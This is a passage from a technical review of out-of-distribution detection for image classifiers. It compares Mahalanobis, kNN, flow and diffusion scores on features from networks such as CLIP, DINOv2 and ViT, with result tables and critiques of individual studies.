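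### Combining several extractors

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, observes that different extractors miss different things. The method fits two diffusion models for each extractor (CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50), one on raw features and one on standardized features. It converts each likelihood to a percentile among held-out ID images and uses the lowest as the score. If an image is at the 40th percentile for CLIP, the 62nd for DINOv2 and the 0.3rd for ResNet-50, the method uses the 0.3rd.

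This is Tippett's rule for combining statistical tests. It needs recalibration because more tests mean more false alarms. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 14% of ID images. Bhuyan sets the final threshold on held-out ID data, which requires no OOD images.

The comparison includes kNN on the same features when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data. CIFAR-10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

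| Features | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | kNN | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| CLIP | Diffusion | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | kNN | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | kNN | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three | Fused diffusion | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

With a single extractor, kNN wins seven of the nine comparisons. The fused detector loses to DINOv2 with kNN on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, but its worst result in the table is 0.942, while kNN with any single extractor falls below that in at least one of the three columns. The fused detector loses this advantage when CIFAR-100 is the ID data, scoring 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and 0.806 on SVHN, compared with 0.930 and 0.881 for DINOv2 with kNN.

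The fusion's main advantage is on corrupted images, which many benchmarks, including OpenOOD, would count as ID because the labels have not changed. When Bhuyan removed ResNet-50, the AUROC on CIFAR-10C fell to 0.834, while the results on SVHN and CIFAR-100 improved slightly. Whether to include ResNet-50 therefore depends on whether the detector should flag corrupted images as OOD.

The experiment also omits the most informative control, which is to fuse three kNN scores with the same rule and no diffusion model. A kNN distance converts to a percentile as easily as a likelihood does, and this fusion would be a strong competitor given how well kNN does on each extractor. Bhuyan's results do include Mahalanobis distance, which scores 0.957 on SVHN, 0.830 on CIFAR-100 and 0.981 on CIFAR-10C, but on the features of a different ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. The fusion's higher score on CIFAR-100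 therefore reflects different features as well as a different density model.

### What the extra modelling costs

Järve and colleagues' diffusion model took about 200 minutes to train on an Nvidia V100 graphics card for each CIFAR dataset and about 19 hours for ImageNet-200. Their diagonal Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor. Ding and colleagues fitted their diffusion model to ImageNet features in only about 12 minutes on a consumer RTX 4090. Bhuyan's six models are large, with 285 million parameters in total, and a single diffusion model for the three extractors' joined features needed 647 million to come close to the same results.

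At test time, a richer density model doesn't always need much more computation than a simple score. One Mahalanobis distance with 2,048 features takes about four million multiplications. An exact kNN search through 1.2 million ImageNet vectors of that length takes about 2.5 billion, and storing the vectors at ordinary precision takes almost 10 gigabytes. Approximate search and smaller samples reduce both figures. A flow needs one pass through a small network, and Zisselman and Tamar found that extracting the features took longer than running the flow. A diffusion likelihood needs many passes because a solver has to follow the whole path, but Ding and colleagues still processed 1,500 feature vectors per second.

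The resources needed to run a small flow are therefore a weak reason to avoid it, at least when the alternative is exact kNN. Tuning is a bigger drawback. Basic Mahalanobis distance has no settings and kNN has one, while a flow or diffusion model needs an architecture, a learning rate and a stopping time. These are usually chosen by likelihood on held-out ID data, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether the choices that raise this likelihood also improve OOD detection.

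### Comparisons on identical features

Järve, Ding and Bhuyan all report kNN and a diffusion likelihood for the same extractors. Leaving out the sets of textures and faces on which nearly every score in Bhuyan's experiments is close to perfect, there are 30 such comparisons:

| Experiments | Comparisons | Diffusion ahead of kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Järve and colleagues | 6 | 0 |
| Ding and colleagues | 9 | 2 |
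| Bhuyan, CIFAR-10 as ID data | 9 | 2 |
| Bhuyan, CIFAR-100 as ID data | 6 | 2 |

The 30 comparisons are not independent, since they share datasets and extractors, and some of the diffusion models were probably undertrained or too small. But all three authors were trying to make diffusion work, so its 24 losses are unlikely to be due to neglect. Four of its six wins are on CLIP or ViT features, which suggests that some extractors produce features with structure that kNN misses.

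There is almost no corresponding evidence for flows. The strongest is Zisselman and Tamar's improvement over Mahalanobis distance, but it comes from intermediate layers of small networks and shrinks to almost nothing with good tuning. Cook and colleagues used modern extractors but left out the simple scores. The missing experiment would compare a single Gaussian, kNN and a one-epoch flow on the same unit-length ViT or DINOv2 features, and it would take little compute.

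## Experiments that apply simple scores to many feature extractors

Researchers have also kept the simple score fixed and changed only the network. The first results on a large dataset suggested that Gaussian scores were ineffective.

### Early failures on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues developed their Mahalanobis detector on small images from at most a hundred classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun and colleagues tried the same score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Its AUROC averaged 0.555 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, barely better than chance, and its FPR@95 averaged 87.4%, so it accepted about seven in eight OOD images. On the scenes in SUN and Places, its AUROC was only about 0.42, worse than chance. The kNN score did much better on the same network, with an AUROC of 0.844 and an FPR@95 of 54.7%.

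Their best-known comparison uses another ResNet-50, trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls feature vectors of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. On these features, kNN had an FPR@95 of 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for SSD+, a detector that fits a Gaussian to each class. With a random 1% of the training vectors, and $k$ lowered from 1,000 to 10, the FPR@95 of kNN rose only slightly, to 39.2%.

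With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the gap between kNN and SSD+ was only 5.45 points, and on an ordinary classifier Mahalanobis distance beat kNN on three of the five OOD sets. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute the larger gap on ImageNet to its many classes and complex images, which make a Gaussian a less realistic description of each class. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the features of a class are normally distributed. They add that inverting a covariance matrix can be numerically unstable.

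A single class has too few images to estimate its own covariance, but pooling the classes solves this. If the features were Gaussian, 1.2 million images would be enough to estimate the shared variance in every direction to within about 8%. More images would not fix two other problems. The shared covariance is an average, so it may describe none of the classes well if they differ a lot, and inverting it magnifies any misfit in the directions of smallest variance.

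In these experiments, kNN also outperformed the Gaussian score, Mahalanobis distance, when the feature extractor was a transformer. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, kNN had the lower FPR@95 on all four OOD sets, averaging 38.0% against 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance.

### Near-OOD detection with pretrained transformers

A year earlier, Mahalanobis distance had worked very well with transformers when the ID data were CIFAR images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, then did the reverse. The best earlier AUROC with CIFAR-100 as ID data was about 0.85.

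| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability, CIFAR-100 as ID | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 as ID | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| BiT, large | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.946 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.979 |
| ViT-B | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| ResNet and ViT-B hybrid | 91.7% | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.985 |

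The researchers also sorted a sample of the images by hand and reached an AUROC of about 0.96, roughly matching the best network. Classification accuracy does not explain the differences between networks. The large BiT, a convolutional network, classifies CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B but is much worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The attention mechanism of transformers does not seem essential, because MLP-Mixer has none and detects them nearly as well as ViT-B.

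Labels in the pretraining data help. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B from the self-supervised DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and got an AUROC of 0.888. A ViT-B with labelled pretraining reached 0.931 when they stopped its fine-tuning at about the same accuracy. However, the 21,000 labelled pretraining classes almost certainly include cars, frogs and ships, so the network had probably already learned to recognize most of the CIFAR-10 classes.

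The same approach worked on DNA. Mahalanobis distance had once scored close to chance on features from a small convolutional classifier of bacterial sequences, and a rerun with that classifier gave an AUROC of 0.648. Fort and colleagues then pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters and fine-tuned it on the ten known classes of bacteria, which raised the AUROC to 0.775. Part of the gain may come from including unlabelled validation sequences in the pretraining, but the result still suggests that weak features were much of the reason for the earlier failure.

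### Feature lengths and the shared covariance

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigate why Mahalanobis distance excels on some transformers and fails on others. They begin with two strong ImageNet classifiers. A SwinV2-B is 87.1% accurate, but with Mahalanobis distance it accepts 58.2% of the near-OOD images in NINCO as in-distribution. A ViT-B trained with augreg, a recipe that combines image augmentation and regularization, is only 84.5% accurate but accepts 31.3%.

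They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length has the average

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert z\rVert_2^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2,$$

and in high dimensions most vectors should come close to it, like the samples in the thin shell of a standard Gaussian. The real lengths in SwinV2-B vary far more, both within classes and between them, and have heavy tails. Longer vectors also tend to get higher Mahalanobis scores, whether they come from ID or OOD images. An OOD image with a short feature vector therefore passes as normal.

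For example, suppose two equally common classes are described by two uncorrelated features. Class A has mean (10, 0) and variance 1 in each feature, and class B has mean (0, 1) and variance 0.01. In both classes, the spread is about 10% of the vectors' length. The shared variance is the average, 0.505, which is about half of A's variance and fifty times B's. An OOD input at (0.7, 0.7) points in a direction halfway between the two classes, but its squared distance to the mean of B is only (0.7² + 0.3²)/0.505 = 1.15. A typical member of A has a squared distance of 3.96 from its own mean, so the detector ranks the OOD input as more normal than a typical member of A.

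Müller and Hein propose to divide every feature vector by its length,

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2},$$

and to compute the class means, the shared covariance and the Mahalanobis distances from the results. They call this Mahalanobis++. In the example, class A moves to the neighbourhood of (1, 0) and class B stays near (0, 1). Both now have a variance of about 0.01 at right angles to their mean and almost none along it, so the shared variance is about 0.005 in each feature.

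| Input | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Average for class A | 3.96 | 2 |
| Average for class B | 0.04 | 2 |
| OOD input at (0.7, 0.7) | 1.15 | about 115 |

The diagnostics on real networks agree with this picture. To measure how far the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of a class departs from the shared one, Müller and Hein compute

$$\mathbb E_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big],\qquad A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

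where $u$ is a random direction, and average over the classes. A class with twice the shared variance in every direction would score 1. Normalization lowers the average from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for another transformer, DeiT3-B. For the ViT-B with augreg it is 0.05 before and after. The features also come closer to a Gaussian along the individual directions that Müller and Hein plot. Another sign is that the 5% of ID test images that the detector wrongly flags come from 728 of the thousand classes instead of 634, so the errors fall less heavily on particular classes.

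To check that length itself matters, they multiplied the feature vectors of OOD images by a constant. Longer vectors made the images easier to detect with the original score, and shorter ones made them harder. Length also explains why Mahalanobis distance can rank images as simple as a black square as normal. Such images activate the network only weakly and so produce short vectors. In a test on 17 kinds of synthetic image, the original score accepted at least 10% of the images for 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained ViT. After normalization, it accepted fewer than 10% for every kind.

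### Results on 44 classifiers

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the score improved on 41 of the 44 classifiers. The table shows averages over the five OOD sets for the models with the largest gains, the strongest models and the exceptions. "21k" marks pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

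| Classifier | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-L, 21k | 38.9% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| ViT-B, 21k, "miil" recipe | 45.0% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, 21k | 30.8% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| EVA02-L, 21k and other data | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ViT-S, augreg | 71.5% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
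| ViT-B, 21k, augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, 21k, augreg | 50.6% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Excluding the contrastive ResNet-50, an outlier, lowers the average improvement by about one point, to about 6.5 points. Two of the three models that got worse are ViTs trained with augreg. Their feature lengths were already roughly what a Gaussian predicts, so normalization had little to correct and presumably removed some useful information. The result for the third, an ordinary ResNet-50, may depend on the choice of OOD sets, because on NINCO alone normalization lowered its FPR@95 from 69.9% to 61.0%.

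NINCO is worth considering separately because its makers removed images that actually belong to ImageNet classes, which still contaminate most of the other sets. On NINCO the average improved more, from 53.8% to 42.9%. Relative Mahalanobis distance started at a better 49.2% and improved to nearly the same level, 43.2%. So subtracting an overall Gaussian and dividing by length seem to correct some of the same faults. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average over eight classifiers fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

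These gains are relevant to whether richer density models are needed. A mixture or a flow could learn heavy tails and differences in spread between classes, which a Gaussian with a shared covariance cannot. Dividing each feature vector by its length removes much of this mismatch and adds nothing to train or tune. Müller and Hein also say that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures on existing ImageNet classifiers have so far not succeeded. Janiak and colleagues have since made the degree of normalization adjustable.

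Among the 44 models, ten architectures appear both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The pretrained version has the lower FPR@95 in every pair, by an average of about 15 points with Mahalanobis++ and 20 points with kNN. For ConvNeXtV2-L, pretraining lowers the FPR@95 of Mahalanobis++ from 36.2% to 18.8%. Changing the pretraining data helped about twice as much as normalizing the features, although exposure to some of the OOD classes during pretraining could explain part of the improvement.

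### Nearest neighbours against Gaussians

These results contradict the early finding that kNN outperforms Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR@95 than kNN on 35 of the 44 ImageNet classifiers without normalization and on all 44 with it.

On the contrastive ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ beats kNN by 2.5 points. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of network when they found kNN 24.77 points ahead of SSD+. The OOD sets differ, but the reversal suggests that their result reflects a weakness of SSD+ more than of Gaussian scores in general. Müller and Hein describe SSD+ as already working on unit-length features, so feature lengths alone cannot explain its poor result. The way it estimates covariances may be the cause.

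The early comparison on ordinary classifiers was uneven because Sun and colleagues gave kNN unit-length vectors, while the standard Mahalanobis score used vectors of any length. Normalization lowered kNN's FPR@95 by 61 points on their contrastive network. They attributed this gain to ID vectors tending to be longer than OOD vectors, since long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein find that this difference in length does not hold for networks in general, so it does not explain every case in which normalization helps.

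How the network is trained also matters. kNN beat the unnormalized Mahalanobis distance by 33 points on the ordinary ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues (75.1% accurate), but did worse by 18 points on the ResNet-50 in the later study (80.9% accurate). The two studies' OOD sets overlap only partly, but a 51-point swing on one architecture is a good reason not to attribute either result to ResNet-50 features in general.

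*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.916 for Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian score, and 0.850 for kNN on features from DINO, a network trained without class labels. The Mahalanobis score uses ImageNet labels to compute the class means, while kNN uses no labels, so the comparison doesn't show how a single Gaussian fitted without labels would perform.

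### Frozen DINOv2 and the effects of fine-tuning

All 44 classifiers had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead starts with six frozen networks of the same size (ViT-B): DINO, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and two versions of CLIP. The researchers used kNN on the first three and the best of four scores on the others. DINOv2 with kNN did best by a large margin, with an average FPR@95 of 29.3% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP.

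They suggest that a caption describes an image as a whole, so training a network to match captions does little to preserve fine visual detail. DINOv2's training favors such detail because it includes reconstructing hidden parts of an image. In a plot of closely related ImageNet classes, DINOv2 features form clearer groups than CLIP features.

On ImageNet-O and NINCO, the paper reports an average of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP. The DINOv2 figure is hard to believe because it implies at most 17.8% on NINCO, where the best result among all the detectors and classifiers that Müller and Hein tested was 18.4%, with a much larger network. The ordering of the extractors seems more reliable than this figure.

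Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four main OOD sets. This seems to conflict with Fort and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned transformers are much better at near-OOD detection. However, the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 that they report compares a pretrained and fine-tuned transformer with earlier methods, so it includes the benefit of pretraining as well as any effect of fine-tuning.

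Other results in Fort and colleagues isolate the effect of fine-tuning better and do show a benefit. Continuing to fine-tune the ViT-B after its accuracy had reached 88.7% raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.955. In a plot, the pretrained transformer separates the CIFAR-100 classes even without fine-tuning, but only the fine-tuned one gives CIFAR-10 cars clearly higher Mahalanobis distances. A small classifier trained on the features with one labelled example from each OOD class reached an AUROC of 0.887 without fine-tuning and 0.987 with it.

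Both findings can be true because fine-tuning on class labels keeps the information that distinguishes the known classes and can discard the rest. In the earlier example with a thousand features, removing the 999 irrelevant ones would raise the AUROC of a Gaussian score from 0.56 to 0.967. But if the OOD data differed in one of the removed features, the AUROC would fall to 0.5, because the remaining feature would not separate the two groups.

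The networks also differ in how well their pretrained features suit the data. CIFAR images are tiny, and a network pretrained on ordinary photographs probably has a lot to gain from adapting to them. DINOv2 already produces good features for photographs like those in ImageNet, so there is less for fine-tuning to improve and more for it to damage. The paper that tests DINOv2 also cites the larger number of classes, which makes the boundaries between ID and OOD data more complex. The two papers use different scores, too, and no single experiment has varied all these factors independently.

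Fine-tuning procedures also vary widely, and the choice can affect detection. Müller and Hein's collection includes two ViT-B models, augreg and augreg2, with the same ImageNet-21k pretraining but different fine-tuning. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate (85.1% versus 84.5%), but plain Mahalanobis distance has an FPR@95 of 54.2% on augreg2 and 25.7% on augreg. Normalizing the features changes these rates to 38.2% and 28.3%, so feature length explains much of the gap but not all of it.

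The DINOv2 experiments support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the network with a form of mixup, which trains on blends of two images, made features longer and detection slightly worse, with an average FPR@95 of 30.4% instead of 29.3%. Adding a penalty on length lowered the average to 23.9%. The full method also replaces the network's last block with several copies, each responsible for a group of related classes, and reaches 17.0%. It still uses kNN as its score, so the whole improvement comes from the features.

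### Refinements of the simple scores

Some researchers have tried to improve the score without fitting a richer density model. Guo and colleagues recompute the covariance for every test input. They take the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the directions where ID features vary least, and reduce the covariance along that part. They aim to stop unusual training images from inflating the variance in directions that could reveal OOD inputs.

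Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, start from Mahalanobis++ and use the distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. An ID image usually lies close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot, whereas an OOD image tends to be far from every class. Their score adds this variance, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$S(x)=-\min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(\hat z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[\mathrm{MD}_c(\hat z)\big],$$

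where a higher value means a more normal input.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a kNN score and a Mahalanobis score together. The kNN part uses penultimate features, while the Mahalanobis part uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer of the network. Measured by AUROC, the refinements add the following to the simple scores they start from:

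| Refinement | Network and data | Simple score | Refined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance calibration | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.684 | 0.874 |
| | ViT, ImageNet | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| | Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| | DeiT, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.850 |
| | DINO, ImageNet | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| MahaVar | Average of three networks, ImageNet | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
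| COMBOOD | ResNet-50, ImageNet, near-OOD | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| | ResNet-50, ImageNet, far-OOD | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 0.824 | 0.859 |

The simple score is plain Mahalanobis distance for covariance calibration, Mahalanobis++ for MahaVar, and kNN for COMBOOD. The only large gain is from 0.684 to 0.874 with the ResNet-50, and most of it comes from normalization. Guo and colleagues' method also works on unit-length features, and in their ablation Mahalanobis distance on such features already reaches 0.825, about three quarters of the gain. On the transformers, where the plain score was already better, recomputing the covariance adds at most 0.01.

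MahaVar's gain also depends on the network. It is 0.012 on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.003 on ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute this to ViT-B's features having only 768 dimensions. Their theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which requires at least 999 dimensions for a thousand classes. The weight $\alpha$ is a practical drawback because they tune it on a validation set of OOD images. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC on ResNet-50 from 0.928 to 0.893. A ratio-based variant that needs no weight did about as well on that network, with an AUROC of 0.884 against MahaVar's 0.882.

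COMBOOD helps most with far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it raises the AUROC on house numbers from 0.842 to 0.977, but it lowers the near-OOD average. Rajasekaran and colleagues report that the combination works best when its two parts use different features, because the extreme values keep information from earlier layers that the penultimate features have lost.

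## Correlational studies of feature geometry

Mahalanobis distance can work very well on one network and poorly on another that classifies images equally well. OOD data are rarely available in advance, so it would help to predict this difference in performance from ID features alone. Janiak and colleagues looked for feature properties that correlate with good detection. They took 22 public transformers from seven families: ViT, DeiT3, CLIP, DINOv2, and three trained to fill in hidden parts of images (MAE, BEiTv2 and EVA02). The networks differ in size, pretraining data and whether they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted class means and a shared covariance to ImageNet training features, then averaged FPR@95 over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

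### Accuracy and the last stage of training

Janiak and colleagues found that accuracy, the easiest property to check, is an unreliable guide to OOD detection. Under Mahalanobis distance, for example, a BEiTv2 with 85.5% accuracy accepts 40.2% of OOD images, while a ViT-B with 78.5% accuracy accepts 35.7%. They also report accuracy gaps of more than 10 points with no improvement in detection. More accurate networks still tend to detect better. Across the 21 networks for which they list both figures, the correlation between accuracy and FPR@95 is about −0.5.

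These figures also depend on the test set-up. Müller and Hein used the same five OOD sets and a ViT-B with the same kind of training, but measured an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR@95 of 25.7%. The networks may be the same, so the ten-point gap suggests that the two groups prepared the images differently.

The labels used in training seem to matter more, but their effect depends on the score. The table compares networks of the same size (base).

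| Network | Labels used in training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | None | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| | ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-21k | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| | ImageNet | 40.2% | 39.1% |
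| DINOv2 | None | 33.8% | 41.4% |

Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance can disagree about which extractor has the better features. Under plain distance, networks whose training ended on ImageNet labels score much better than those that stopped at ImageNet-21k. Under relative distance, the order reverses for EVA02 and BEiTv2. A likely reason is that a network trained to separate 21,000 classes keeps many distinctions that are irrelevant to ImageNet's thousand, and subtracting the overall Gaussian removes them. By contrast, relative distance makes DINOv2 almost 8 points worse.

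### Which directions separate ID from OOD data

Squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the covariance, so one can ask which terms of the sum do the detecting. Janiak and colleagues measure the separation along each direction as

$$S_i=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}\big[(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c))^2\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\big[(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c))^2\big]\Big),$$

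where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the class closest to $z$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. They also recomputed the detector with only the $K$ directions of largest variance, or only the $K$ of smallest variance.

Large separations did not guarantee good detection. The BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet has larger $S_i$ along many directions than the one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but detects OOD images no better. This can happen because $S_i$ compares averages and does not measure how much the sum over directions varies between images. Suppose 100 directions each contribute 1 on average for ID images and 2 for OOD images. If the contributions are independent, the ID total is about 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so an OOD total of 200 is easy to detect. If they all rise and fall together, the standard deviation is about 141, and the same difference of 100 is hard to detect.

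Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. The ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k did best with mainly low-variance directions. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the high-variance directions carried the signal in CIFAR features. Keeping only the high-variance directions is a common way to make a density model easier to fit, but on some networks it would discard most of the signal.

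### Local dimension and the within-class spectrum

Janiak and colleagues then compared detection with many summaries of the ID features and settled on two. The local intrinsic dimension $m$ is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. They estimate it from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to a point's nearest neighbours, with $k=50$, and average over the dataset:

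$$m_k(z)=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The formula works because the number of neighbours within radius $r$ grows as $r^m$ when the data fill $m$ dimensions evenly. The ratio $r_j/r_k$ is then about $(j/k)^{1/m}$. The logarithm of $j/k$ averages about −1, so the bracket is about $-1/m$ and the estimate is about $m$. For example, if halving the radius leaves 25 of 50 neighbours, the data are locally one-dimensional, and if it leaves about 6, they are locally three-dimensional.

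The other summary describes how the within-class variance is distributed across directions. It is the steepness $|s|$ of a straight line, $\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i$, fitted to the log eigenvalues of the within-class covariance, sorted from largest to smallest. It is large when a few directions hold most of the variance. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.001 over 768 directions, $|s|$ is about 0.009.

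Across the networks, a lower product $m|s|$ went with a lower FPR@95 for plain, relative and label-free Mahalanobis distance. Janiak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a low local dimension requires compact classes and a high one allows looser classes. This account doesn't fit the result well, because they treat a steep spectrum as a sign of compact classes. The trade-off would therefore make a low $m$ with a low $|s|$ a bad combination, yet that combination gives the lowest product.

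Their analysis of the score itself offers a better explanation. Write $\delta=z-\mu_c$ for an input's deviation from the class mean and $p_i$ for the share of its squared length along $u_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(z)=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

If the variance is the same in every direction, the score depends only on the length of the deviation. If the variances in two directions are 1 and 0.01, a deviation of length 1 scores 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second. A steep spectrum can therefore spread out the scores of ID images. This raises the threshold needed to accept 95% of them, which lets in more OOD images.

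The spectrum has this effect only if the features depart from the Gaussian model. If every class is Gaussian with the shared covariance, deviations along low-variance directions are correspondingly short, so Mahalanobis distance has the same distribution whatever the eigenvalues are. Janiak and colleagues found that length and sum tend to offset each other, but only partly. The slope may therefore be a proxy for the mismatch between the features and the Gaussian. Adding $m$ to a regression on the spectrum improved the prediction of how much the sum varies, but the formula does not explain why.

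They also rotated the deviations and altered the eigenvalues, and the spread of ID scores changed as expected. These experiments confirm what drives that spread but do not test whether reducing it improves detection.

### Scaling feature lengths by degrees

Müller and Hein's normalization divides each feature vector by its full length. Janiak and colleagues make this adjustable with radial scaling,

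$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

which changes a length $\lVert z\rVert$ to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$ and leaves the direction alone. Setting $\beta=0$ keeps the original features and $\beta=1$ gives every vector length 1. Vectors of length 10 and 40 get lengths of about 3.2 and 6.3 with $\beta=0.5$, and 100 and 1,600 with $\beta=-1$. The detector then fits its means and covariance to the rescaled features.

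The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD sets. To choose it without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ on held-out ImageNet training images for a range of values from −2 to 2. The resulting curve usually has a peak or a trough inside the range, and they take the interior $\beta$ whose product differs most from the average of the two endpoints. The same value then serves for all five OOD sets. Their main comparison covers 12 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, and their appendix extends it to 21. Average FPR@95 was as follows:

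| Score | 12 networks | 21 networks | 21 networks, NINCO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| kNN | 40.1% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ (unit length) | 36.0% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.3% | 37.2% | 44.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 38.3% | 42.8% |
| Relative, unit length | 36.1% | 37.5% | 42.1% |
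| Relative, chosen β | 35.8% | 37.3% | 41.8% |

Every Gaussian score beats kNN on average, in line with Müller and Hein's results. Choosing $\beta$ gains only 0.7 points over unit length on the 12 networks and 0.4 on the 21, where it does better on 13 networks and worse on 6. Choosing $\beta$ helps most when normalization hurts performance. On a ViT-L, unit length raises FPR@95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ keeps it at 25.3%. On NINCO, whose images are close to ImageNet's, switching to relative distance helps much more than any rescaling.

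The selection rule also seems to conflict with the finding that motivated it. Across networks, a lower $m|s|$ is associated with better detection, but within one network the rule usually selects the $\beta$ where the product is highest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. The rule may work partly because it avoids extreme values of $\beta$. Janiak and colleagues compare it with fixed values of 0 and 1, but a fixed value in between, such as 0.5, would be a harder test.

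### The limits of public checkpoints

Radial scaling changes only the geometry of one network's features, but comparing public checkpoints does not isolate the effect of geometry. A CLIP model and a DeiT3 model differ in their training images, objectives and fine-tuning, any of which could affect both $m|s|$ and FPR@95. A correlation between $m|s|$ and FPR@95 therefore does not imply that lowering $m|s|$ would improve detection.

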